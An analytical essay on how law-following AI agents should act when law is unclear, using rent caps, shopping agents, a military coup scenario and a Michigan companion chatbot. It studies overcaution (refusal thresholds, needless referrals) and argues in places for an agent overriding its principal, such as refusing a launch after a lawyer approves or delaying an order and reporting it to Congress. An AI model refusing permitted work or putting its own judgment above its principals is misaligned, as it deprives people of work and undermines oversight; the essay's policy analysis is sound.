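An agent that treats whatever the law doesn't prohibit as permitted doesn't impose its own rules by refusing requests, so the power goes to its principal instead. This is harmless when the principal wants to buy a kettle. But a landlord who moves half a city's tenants onto 364-day leases that fall outside the rent cap has in effect repealed the cap for them, without giving them a say. If anyone is making law here, it is the landlord rather than the agent. The council can amend the cap, but the tenants pay the higher rent until it does.

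When the agent relies on its own reading of the law, it and its developer gain power. In the workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues ask how an agent should resolve the trade-offs built into many legal rules, such as those between consumers and corporations. A developer can take a side in such disputes for millions of people with one sentence in the agent's instructions, which most of them will never see, whereas a human lawyer takes sides one client at a time. A court can still overrule the agent's reading if somebody brings a case.

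In a legal gap, customers are subject to the agent's forecast and the developer's 5% threshold until a court rules, and no legislature or court chose that threshold. This weakens the apparent advantage of prediction, which is that it defers to courts' authority to settle what a statute means.

Following soft law gives power to agencies and to whoever drafts industry codes. An agency can revise its guidance quickly, but anyone else has a harder time correcting it. Because guidance does not bind the public, American judges often decline to review it until the agency enforces the statute against somebody. If every company's AI agent follows the guidance, the agency never has to enforce the statute, and no judge examines its interpretation. An industry code lacks even that check, unless a court considers it when deciding what reasonable care requires.

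Acting on pending law does worst on both questions. A member of Congress can propose a rule by introducing a bill but has no authority to impose it. The rule is also hard to correct, because most bills die without a vote. A bill introduced in January 2027 that never gets a vote remains pending until that Congress ends in January 2029, so an agent could hold its customers to the bill for two years without its opponents getting a chance to vote it down.

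### Disputes that never reach a court

Relying on legal predictions looks less safe when millions of people use copies of the same model. The Ninth Circuit could rule on shopping agents in August only because Perplexity's browser, Comet, had kept shopping on Amazon after Amazon objected. If Comet and every other shopping agent had estimated the legal risk at 41% and stopped because that exceeded a 5% threshold, Amazon would have had nobody to sue. The estimate would still be 41%, with no ruling to prove it wrong, and customers would face a ban that neither Congress nor any court had adopted.

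Human disagreement usually prevents this. Imagine that 100,000 people face the same unsettled legal question, that 2% of them go ahead despite the risk, and that each of those has a one in a thousand chance of being sued. The chance of at least one lawsuit from these 2,000 disputed acts is:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

If all 100,000 people use the same model and it refuses, there are no disputed acts and no lawsuit.

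The developer would not find the mistake in its own records either. When an agent wrongly allows something, the injured party may sue, and the developer learns of the error, but when the agent wrongly refuses, usually nothing happens. Judges have the same difficulty with bail, since they never learn whether a defendant they kept in jail would have turned up for trial. A developer that adjusted its agent after every lost lawsuit would make the agent more and more cautious, even if it was too cautious to begin with.

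American law offers a partial solution. Someone with a real dispute can ask a federal court for a declaratory judgment, which states the parties' rights without anyone having to break the law first. In *MedImmune v. Genentech* (2007), the Supreme Court let a drug company challenge a patent while still paying royalties under it. Perplexity could perhaps have kept its browser off Amazon and asked a court whether Amazon was entitled to exclude it. But someone must have enough at stake to pay for such a suit. A developer might sue over access to the country's largest online shop, but is much less likely to sue over whether a florist may reuse a supplier's photographs.

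Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law?*, argues more generally that legal systems need some disobedience to develop. He compares law to evolution, in which small deviations in DNA give natural selection something to work on. Small deviations from the law can similarly help courts and legislators see which rules have become unfair. Technology that makes a violation impossible, such as software that stops drones from flying near airports, removes those signals and can also bypass the judges who would have heard the case. Custers does not want lawlessness, and he accepts that people take rules less seriously when behaviour departs too far from them.

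*The Value of Breaking the Law*, a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, gives the example of same-sex marriage in Minnesota. The state legalised it in 2013, but until 2001 its sodomy laws had effectively made homosexuality illegal. If the police had caught every offender since the 1850s, voters would have had little chance to know any gay couples and change their minds.

The comparison with evolution is loose. Mutations are random, while people who defy an unjust law usually have a reason for choosing that law, and legislators learn nothing from most fraud. Law-following agents also leave people free to do a disputed thing themselves. Custers's worry is therefore most serious where the disputed activity requires an agent, as with shopping agents. A customer who buys the kettle herself does not test whether the law allows her agent to buy it.

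Automatic compliance can also change the effect of rules that a legislature did adopt. O'Keefe and colleagues cite research on what would happen if automated monitoring replaced selective enforcement of the EU's data protection law. They warn that rarely enforced rules could start to have real effects, even where legislators never intended anyone to apply them so aggressively. Agents that always obeyed those rules would have a similar effect. The legislature chose the rules, so this is not quite lawmaking, but it may have chosen them expecting most people to ignore them sometimes. The effect is also fairly easy to correct, because people notice it. The proceedings cite a news report that Zurich scrapped a speed camera on one street after it had issued millions in fines. People are much less likely to organise against an agent's refusals if they don't realise that the refusals are a general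 policy.

### Law that nobody can argue with

Weber (2020), in *Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?*, imagines software that lets anyone predict with certainty how the law applies to anything, through calculations that nobody can inspect. Some legal futurists look forward to this "legal singularity" because it would end legal uncertainty. Weber assumes for the sake of argument that it will arrive, and asks how it would affect the rule of law.

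Weber's answer depends on why people want law to be predictable. Predictable law lets people plan their affairs, a reason he traces to Thomas Hobbes. It also restrains arbitrary power, a reason he traces to John Locke, because officials have to govern through rules that people can understand and dispute. The software would be excellent for planning but bad for restraining power. A tenant could learn that she would lose her case without learning why, so she would have nothing to argue against. Weber also worries that a system that treats each person as a unique collection of data would weaken the idea that the same law applies to everyone.

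Today's forecasts are far from certain, but they can still end a dispute if enough agents act on them. If every agent obeys a forecast that is right 70% of the time and no case follows, the dispute ends just as it would with a perfect forecast. The earlier limits on permissible predictions help because an agent that may rely only on reasons a court could openly give can tell the tenant those reasons, and she can then dispute them.

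### One judge and every agent

Deferring to courts can also give a ruling far more reach than it has in law. Besides the risk that one judge's odd philosophy would steer every agent, *Law-Following AI* warns that ordinary judicial mistakes would do more harm. It also warns that people would have more reason to pressure judges as agents' actions came to matter more.

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to block a government policy for everyone when relief for the plaintiffs would be enough. If all agents treated each district court ruling as settled law, they would restore much of individual judges' nationwide influence and extend it to private disputes.

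The randomly chosen panels that the article suggests would build on an existing procedure. Congress already sends certain election cases to panels of three judges, because those cases require an unusual degree of public acceptance. Suppose that 15% of district judges hold some eccentric view of a statute. A single judge chosen at random would apply that view 15% of the time. The chance that at least two of three randomly chosen judges hold it is:

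3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³ ≈ 0.06

Random selection would help even more where plaintiffs can now choose a court that they know has an eccentric judge. It doesn't help with mistakes that most judges share. If 60% of them misread the statute, a panel would adopt the misreading about 65% of the time. A panel also can't correct a forecast unless someone brings a case.

### When the governed write the rules

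The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned job discrimination but left much unclear about how to comply. Employers adopted anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures, some of which changed little in practice. Over time, judges came to treat the existence of these procedures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations a law regulates help determine what it requires.

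AI agents could speed this up. Suppose a few developers adopt a code under which shopping agents announce themselves to every website, and within a month nearly all agents do so. A court later has to decide whether an agent that didn't announce itself behaved reasonably, and finds it careless because almost every other agent does. Agents that predict court decisions then treat the announcement as a legal duty. The developers' preference has become law, although at each step someone seemed to be deferring to someone else.

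Kolt and colleagues cite Edelman's work when they describe the circle in which AI systems help write the law that governs them. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt 2026) gives some early examples. In 2023 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed an ordinance about water meters that ChatGPT had written, and most councillors found out only afterwards. Several Claude models helped draft Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Both texts remain under human control, since the council can repeal its ordinance and Anthropic can rewrite its constitution. Kolt is more concerned about agents drafting rules in which they have a stake, such as lenient cryptocurrency regulations that would make their own transactions easier.

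Kolt also warns of a "legal monoculture", because most agents will probably run on a handful of underlying models. If three people independently check a draft regulation, and each has a 10% chance of missing a certain flaw, the chance that all three miss it is one in a thousand. If an agency's drafting tool, a company's compliance agent and a judge's research assistant all run on one model with the same blind spot, the chance could be close to one in ten. *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* raises a similar worry, arguing that the more AI perfects both legislation and obedience to it, the more the legal regulation of AI depends on AI.

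One response Kolt and colleagues consider is to limit AI's role in lawmaking and keep consequential legal decisions with humans. A legislature's vote is the most obvious such decision, and an agent that acts on a pending bill does not wait for it. In the worst case, one copy of a model would draft a bill and other copies would start enforcing it before any human had voted.

### A bill written by the agent's developer

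In October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its main provisions. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court. The bill would also override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

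Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called Anthropic's draft much weaker and wrote that the company's business interests seemed to have outweighed its safety concerns. One complaint was that outside evaluators would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said evaluators would therefore compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

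Anthropic defended the substance of the draft. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the draft set out proposals from the company's Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic had been promoting to federal and state lawmakers since June. The spokesperson called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". But Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and told lawmakers it would rewrite that part.

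The text Politico published was a discussion draft, so it was anticipated rather than pending law. But suppose a member of Congress introduced it unchanged, and a California agency was using an agent built on Claude to check whether AI companies had reported safety incidents as state law requires. In one case, the state's rule is unclear about whether a company had to report. An agent that gave weight to pending law would lean towards finding no duty, because the bill would override the state's rule. The company that built the agent would then benefit from a bill it had written and Congress had not passed.

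There is no evidence that any Claude model behaves this way, and the same problem would arise with any developer that lobbies. A general instruction to anticipate legislation would be enough to cause it, even without bad intentions. Companies, unions and charities can all properly draft bills, largely because elected members later decide whether to adopt, amend or ignore them. An agent that acts on a bill before they decide removes that safeguard.

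Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act also compete. An agent trying to follow pending law on AI safety might have to choose between them, and a developer that wrote one of them has a conflict of interest in telling it which to follow. The developer could instruct its agent to ignore every bill it had drafted or lobbied on, but for a large AI company this would exclude most of the important bills about AI.

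### Permission to fill gaps

An agent that fills a legal gap does not usurp anyone's power if somebody with authority has asked it to. Some legal systems explicitly give judges this permission. Article 1 of the Swiss Civil Code, in force since 1912, requires a judge who finds no answer in the statute or customary law to decide by the rule she would make if she were the legislator, following established scholarship and case law.

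A Swiss judge who uses this power makes law openly. She has to think of a general rule, which makes it harder to favour the party she likes. The loser can usually appeal, and parliament can change the rule for later cases. The power also has limits. For example, a Swiss court cannot punish anyone for something that no statute made a crime.

It is less clear who could give an AI agent a similar mandate. Its principal can do so only for her own affairs. A shopkeeper can let her agent decide how her returns policy should treat opened boxes, but she can't authorise it to decide what she legally owes her suppliers. A developer has no lawmaking power to pass on. Its terms of service may bind customers who accept them, but they don't bind a tenant whose landlord uses the agent, because the tenant never accepted them. That leaves legislatures and the bodies they can lawfully delegate to.

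In the United States, a statute that gave this power directly to a company's model might be unconstitutional. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners' representatives set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. One reason was that the law gave private parties power over their competitors. But in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company calculates the figures, because the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decision. So Congress could probably let an AI system propose answers to open legal questions, if a public agency decided whether to adopt them.

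For example, Congress could have an agency issue binding interim rules on when shopping agents may enter a website. The rules would expire once Congress legislated on the point. AI agents could help find the gaps and draft the rules, and the public could comment on them. Once the agency had adopted a rule, the AI agents would be following enacted law, so they would not need the Swiss judge's power.

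Until a legislature does something like this, a developer has to decide what its agent does when the law is unclear. Some unauthorised rulemaking is therefore unavoidable, but the developer can make it easier to correct. It can publish the rules its agent uses in legal gaps, and have the agent tell a customer when a refusal reflects company policy instead of settled law. The customer would then know whether to complain to the company or to her representative in Congress.

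### Whose word the agent should take

Even an agent with a clear mandate has to know whose statement of the law to believe. Davidson (2026), in *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, argues that if AI systems are to refuse illegal orders, how the law is put into practice becomes critical, including whether an AI judges legality itself or defers to human authorities. In one invented scenario, General Rennick commands a corps of autonomous vehicles, drones and robots through an AI system. He orders it to secure the Capitol and presents an authenticated memo from the Office of Legal Counsel. The memo concludes that the deployment is lawful under the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use troops inside the country in some emergencies.

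The AI system finds the memo's reasoning unsound and has no other evidence that anyone has invoked the Act. It does not know that the new head of the office is an associate of the general. If it obeys, it may help carry out a coup that the Supreme Court would consider illegal, but refusing puts its own judgment above that of the office whose opinions bind the executive branch.

A mistaken refusal is much easier to correct than mistaken compliance. If the deployment is genuine, the president can confirm it within minutes, whereas a successful coup could disable the bodies that might reverse it. The AI system also may not need an elaborate legal theory. The Insurrection Act gives its powers to the president, not to generals, and requires the president to issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to disperse, so the system can check whether that proclamation exists. This check would fail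 if the president were behind the coup and had issued one. The system would then have to judge whether the emergency was real, a question on which courts have traditionally deferred to presidents.

In another of Davidson's scenarios, nobody breaks the law. A future American military is fully automated, but thousands of officers each command a different part of it. An AI system receives a lawful order to connect all the parts to a single terminal, which would let whoever held it, even a thief, direct the entire force. Refusing would impose a rule that no authorised body had chosen, but complying might leave no body able to correct what the terminal's holder did next. The AI system could delay the work and report the order to Congress, which has the power to forbid such a terminal, but only if the system's designers had decided in advance that it may bypass its commander.

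## What wrong guesses cost, and rules that combine the positions

When the law is unclear, an agent can hold back from something that turns out to be lawful, or do something that turns out to be unlawful. The second mistake is by far the worse one in Davidson's example of the general at the Capitol, but not for every request.

A mistaken refusal mostly harms the principal. She can often undo the harm, as the woman in California could by buying the kettle herself, but a nurse whose agent won't apply for a visa before the deadline may be unable to apply later. Refusals may also affect some groups more than others. O'Keefe and colleagues warn in the workshop proceedings that a model might learn that men commit more violent crime than women, and then refuse a man's request when it would grant the same request from a woman.

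When an agent breaks the law by mistake, the harm falls mostly on someone who never chose the agent. Money can repair some of these harms, but no payment can restore a prisoner's eyesight, and some wrongdoers cannot pay. The workshop participants disagreed about how much lawsuits would deter private companies, because insurers will often pay the damages. Insurance makes companies more careful only if insurers can price the risk or reduce it, and insurance against hacking does not seem to have improved security much.

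Legislatures could make some violations easier to undo. *Law-Following AI* suggests letting people cancel a contract if an AI henchman tricked them into it, and voiding official acts by AI agents that nobody had shown to be law-following. These changes would help a tenant who was tricked into a bad lease, but not the prisoner.

### Weighing the two mistakes

A simple rule compares the expected cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the act is unlawful, *H* the harm if it is, and *B* the benefit if it is not. The agent refrains when:

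*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

Suppose *p* is 0.3 and *B* is 2, with *B* and *H* measured on the same scale. If *H* is 10, the expected harm is 3.0 and the expected benefit is 1.4, so the agent refrains. If *H* is 4, the expected harm falls to 1.2, so the agent proceeds. This rule is an illustration, not a proposal from the literature on law-following AI. It resembles the negligence test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which compares the burden of a precaution with the likelihood and size of the accident it might prevent.

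Rearranging the formula shows that the agent should refrain when *p* is above *B* / (*B* + *H*). This threshold is about 17% when *H* is 10 and 33% when *H* is 4. A fixed threshold of 5% makes sense only if a violation would do 19 times as much harm as a lawful act would do good.

If the threshold for refusing is too low, an agent can give up more benefit than the harm it avoids. Suppose it receives 1,000 requests, each with a 10% chance of being unlawful, and each producing a benefit of 2 if lawful or a harm of 4 if unlawful. With a 5% threshold, it refuses them all, which avoids an expected harm of 400 but gives up an expected benefit of 1,800.

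### Whose harm counts

*H* has to measure harm to the people the law protects. If it measured only the principal's expected penalties, the agent would act like Holmes's bad man and dump solvent in the river whenever detection was unlikely.

Penalties are an especially poor measure of harm when the principal has little money. Suppose a dangerous product would do $50 million of harm, but the company selling it has only $1 million. An agent that counted only what its principal could lose would underestimate the harm by a factor of fifty, and the poorer the company, the more risks the agent would take. Companies accused of serious harm do run out of money. Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, faced several lawsuits over the deaths of minors and is now bankrupt.

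Estimating *H* gives the agent discretion, because an agent that thinks a law is pointless could assign almost no harm to breaking it. A developer could limit this discretion by publishing a scale of harms, with death and loss of liberty near the top. A statute's maximum penalty is also useful evidence of how seriously the legislature took the wrong, provided the agent does not discount the penalty by the chance of getting caught.

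Under the formula, a large enough benefit can still justify an act that is almost certainly illegal. If *p* is 0.99, *H* is 10 and *B* is 2,000, the expected benefit is 20 and the expected harm is 9.9, so the agent would go ahead. A law-following AI therefore also needs a fixed limit, such as a rule against any act that is more likely than not to be unlawful, whatever the benefit.

The formula also leaves out harm from lawful acts, such as the harm a legal product can do to people. An agent that refuses a task because of such harm is relying on ethics or on its developer's policy, and it should tell its principal so.

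### How much legal risk to allow

O'Keefe and his co-authors say that an agent may run some legal risk, and the question in the workshop proceedings is whether an act runs an "undue" risk of violating the law. The cost rule gives one way to define "undue", because it allows more risk when a violation would do little harm. Kolt and colleagues let designers choose the required level of assurance, which could be either a formal guarantee or a probability of compliance. A guarantee may be possible for a spending limit, but not for a standard like "reasonable care".

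O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, would give government AI agents less latitude than private ones. They feel strongly that agents must be law-following if they carry out surveillance, investigations, prosecutions, law enforcement or imprisonment, but take no firm position on private agents. They point out that courts prefer to stop constitutional violations with injunctions rather than treat damages as the price of committing them.

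Their distinction is partly about coercion, and they doubt that an agent designing leaflets for national parks needs the same strictness. This seems right, because caution by a government agent can do harm. The workshop proceedings give the example of an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to fire on a lawful target and so endangers the soldiers relying on it. Withholding someone's housing benefit over a legal doubt also does harm.

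So a lower ceiling makes sense when the government is about to use force or take away someone's liberty, privacy or property. Suppose a police agent estimates a 5% chance that searching a suspect's phone without a warrant is illegal. With *H* at 10 and *B* at 2, the cost rule would permit the search, since 0.5 is less than 1.9. With a 1% ceiling for coercive acts, the agent would instead ask a judge for a warrant, which usually causes only a small delay and gives the decision to someone with authority to make it.

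### A companion chatbot in Michigan

Suppose that in late November 2026 a company asks its AI agent to launch a companion chatbot for teenagers in Michigan. A companion chatbot simulates an ongoing relationship with its user. This one plays a devoted friend, awards points for long conversations, and cannot detect when a user is suicidal. The agent would publish the app, turn on subscriptions and buy advertisements.

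Michigan has no statute specifically about companion chatbots, but its general law on negligence and defective products applies. Twelve other states had passed such statutes by September (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). Three were in force then, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and to have a procedure for detecting suicidal messages and referring users to help. In late October New York, one of the twelve, enacted wider limits on how chatbots may behave with children (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

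Michigan's own bill, Senate Bill 760, passed the state Senate by 20 votes to 17 on 29 April 2026 and then went to a House committee, according to *2025 Senate Bill 760* (2025). In November, the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) still listed it as having passed one chamber. The bill would require age checks and restrict features that imitate human emotion or keep young users online. Both the attorney general and private individuals could enforce it. It will expire when the legislature's two-year session ends in December unless the House passes it first.

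The tracker covers only bills that have passed at least one chamber. Its August version (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed nine failed bills, including one that Arizona's governor vetoed, and sixteen enacted laws, some from 2025. Hawaii and Washington appear on both lists because each dropped one chatbot bill and enacted another.

Michigan's agencies do not appear to have published guidance on companion chatbots. The closest official document, a set of rules that Colorado's attorney general proposed in August, does not apply in Michigan. The example assumes that Michigan's attorney general has published guidance advising companies to check users' ages, respond to suicidal messages and stop rewarding long conversations.

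### What *Garcia* decided

The best-known court case on companion chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI in a Florida federal court after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that his conversations with a chatbot based on *Game of Thrones* had caused his death. The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred her claims.

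Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that on 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway rejected that argument, saying she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". Legal Newsline reports that she dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She let others go ahead, including claims against Google over its alleged role in the technology. But according to the Free Speech Center, she let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, so it still had a free-speech defence.

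The ruling does not bind Michigan courts and is weak evidence of what one would do. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling shows that a lawsuit like Garcia's can proceed, not that the company would lose it. FIRE, a free-speech group, explains in its account of the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, that companies usually cannot appeal such a ruling immediately. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury heard the evidence.

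Whether free speech protects chatbots remains in dispute. AEI, a conservative think tank, argues in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) that Judge Conway was wrong. In another Florida case, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the Florida State University attack that killed her husband. OpenAI replied in September 2026 that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow has since argued that the First Amendment does not shield the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

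### How the four basic rules would handle the launch

An agent that follows only enacted law and treats silence as permission might launch the chatbot at once, because no Michigan statute mentions one. That would be a mistake, since negligence law already requires reasonable care. An agent that applied that standard for itself would probably ask the company to add a response to suicidal messages before launch. It might not object to the points.

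An agent that predicts court decisions might put the chance that a court would hold the launch unlawful at 30%. With *H* at 10 and *B* at 2, it refrains. If the company removes the points and adds a response to suicidal messages, the chance might fall to 10%. The expected harm is then 1.0 and the expected benefit 1.8, so the agent launches. With a 5% threshold, it would refuse even the safer version.

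These figures are invented, and the answer depends heavily on *H*. If *H* is above 18, the agent should not launch even the safer version. Estimating *H* means averaging a small chance of a teenager's death with more common harms such as emotional dependence, and nobody has good figures for either.

An agent that follows soft law would make all the changes in the attorney general's guidance and then launch the chatbot. An agent that acts on pending law would probably refuse to launch until the company redesigned the devoted friend, since Senate Bill 760 restricts that kind of feature. If the House does not vote on the bill by the end of December, the second agent will lose its reason for refusing, although the chatbot will be no safer.

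A bill is also an unreliable guide to which products are dangerous. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their main products. An agent that treated such an exemption as evidence that a product is safe would be relying on the company that asked for the exemption.

### Using non-binding norms without obeying them

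The four basic rules can also be combined. Under one combination, the AI treats only enacted law as binding and uses everything else to interpret it. American judges already treat agency guidance in much the same way under *Skidmore*. Kolt and colleagues similarly propose adapting judges' interpretive methods for AI systems whose rules are incomplete.

This works fairly well in Michigan, because "reasonable care" leaves a lot to interpretation. Twelve legislatures have required companies to respond to suicidal messages, which is good evidence that a careful company would do so. As Tobey and colleagues explain, ten of the twelve laws add protections for minors, which generally include limits on rewards such as points. But only Colorado and Georgia require companies to try to estimate users' ages, and Georgia does so only where the risk of sexual content justifies it. The agent should therefore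 insist that the company respond to suicidal messages, argue against awarding points, and let the company decide whether to check ages.

An agent could call almost anything an interpretation of "reasonable". One safeguard would be to require the agent to name the enacted duty it is applying and ask whether it would reach the same conclusion if the pending bill failed. If its conclusion would change, it is obeying the bill rather than interpreting the enacted duty.

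Another combined rule lets non-binding norms add caution but never excuse a breach of enacted law. This illustrative rule, based on the difference between stricter and looser norms, clearly settles some cases. For example, California's chatbot law is in force, so an agent there could not drop the required safeguards just because Congress was considering a bill to override state laws.

In Michigan, this rule would lead the agent to add age checks. But an age check may require teenagers and adults to upload identity documents, which hackers could steal. Reducing one harm can increase another, so the agent still has to compare them. The rule also doesn't limit how many precautions the agent adds. The Future of Privacy Forum counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026, and an agent that followed the strictest clause from each might never launch anything. A developer could let the principal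 decline extra precautions unless the cost rule supports them.

### Pausing and asking

Under a third combination, the agent chooses an option it can reverse, explains its doubts and refers the question to a human. The referral has support, since Kolt and colleagues note that the law of agency sometimes requires human agents to ask their principals for clarification, but the full combination is an illustration.

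In Michigan, the agent would prepare the launch but not publish the app. It would tell the company's lawyer that the missing response to suicidal messages may be negligent, that *Garcia* resolved very little, and that a safer design would lower the risk. Even a trial with only 200 teenagers could not be undone for a teenager it harmed, and closing the service could itself distress users who had become attached to it.

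The lawyer can supply missing facts, correct the agent's reading of the law, and accept a financial risk for the company, but she cannot accept a risk of injury on behalf of teenagers who know nothing about it. If the launch still fails the cost rule after she replies, the agent should not proceed just because she approved it.

The cost rule also shows when it is worth asking a human. Suppose the human always gives the right answer. With *p* at 0.3, *B* at 2 and *H* at 10, the agent would refrain without asking and gain nothing. If it asks, it gains 2 in the 70% of cases where the act is lawful, an average of 1.4. If *H* is 4 instead, the agent would proceed without asking and gain an average of 0.2, so asking adds 1.2. In general, a perfect answer is worth the smaller of *p* × *H* and (1 − *p*) × *B*. A real lawyer's answer is worth less, because she may be wrong.

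If one unit represents $100,000, the company should be willing to pay up to $140,000 for a perfect answer about the original design, far more than a legal opinion usually costs. For the kettle in April, *p* was 0.41, so if both the benefit and the possible harm were $10, a perfect answer would be worth $4.10, less than the price of a phone call to a lawyer. But a million customers might raise the same question, which would make the answer worth $4.1 million in total. The developer should therefore pay for one good legal opinion and let every copy of the agent use it, instead of interrupting each customer.

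Frequent referrals would also frustrate customers, as refusals do. According to the workshop proceedings, refusing too much makes an agent less useful without making anyone safer, and how well developers handle this may determine whether people accept such agents as legitimate. A company whose agent keeps stopping might switch to an AI henchman, which never asks, so too much caution could lead to more lawbreaking.

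### Letting the legislature choose

A fourth combination lets the legislature set the default. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose a version of this for the federal government, which needs money from Congress to buy and run AI agents. Congress could provide the money on the condition that the agents are law-following, and specify what "law-following" means and how to demonstrate it. Going a step beyond their proposal, the specification could also cover unclear law. For example, Congress could require prison agents to refuse any punishment without clear legal authority, and benefits agents to keep paying while an official resolves a doubt.

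This combination has the best claim to authority, since elected lawmakers would decide who bears the consequences of a wrong guess. Some chatbot laws already do this in part. Tobey and colleagues report that Connecticut forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Once that law takes effect, a company there will not be able to launch and wait to see whether anyone gets hurt. Most of the other states instead require reasonable measures to prevent the harm, which gives companies more room to launch but leaves them less certain about what is enough.

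A default is useful only where a legislature has adopted one. Michigan has not, so the company's agent would still need one of the other rules to decide about the launch in November.
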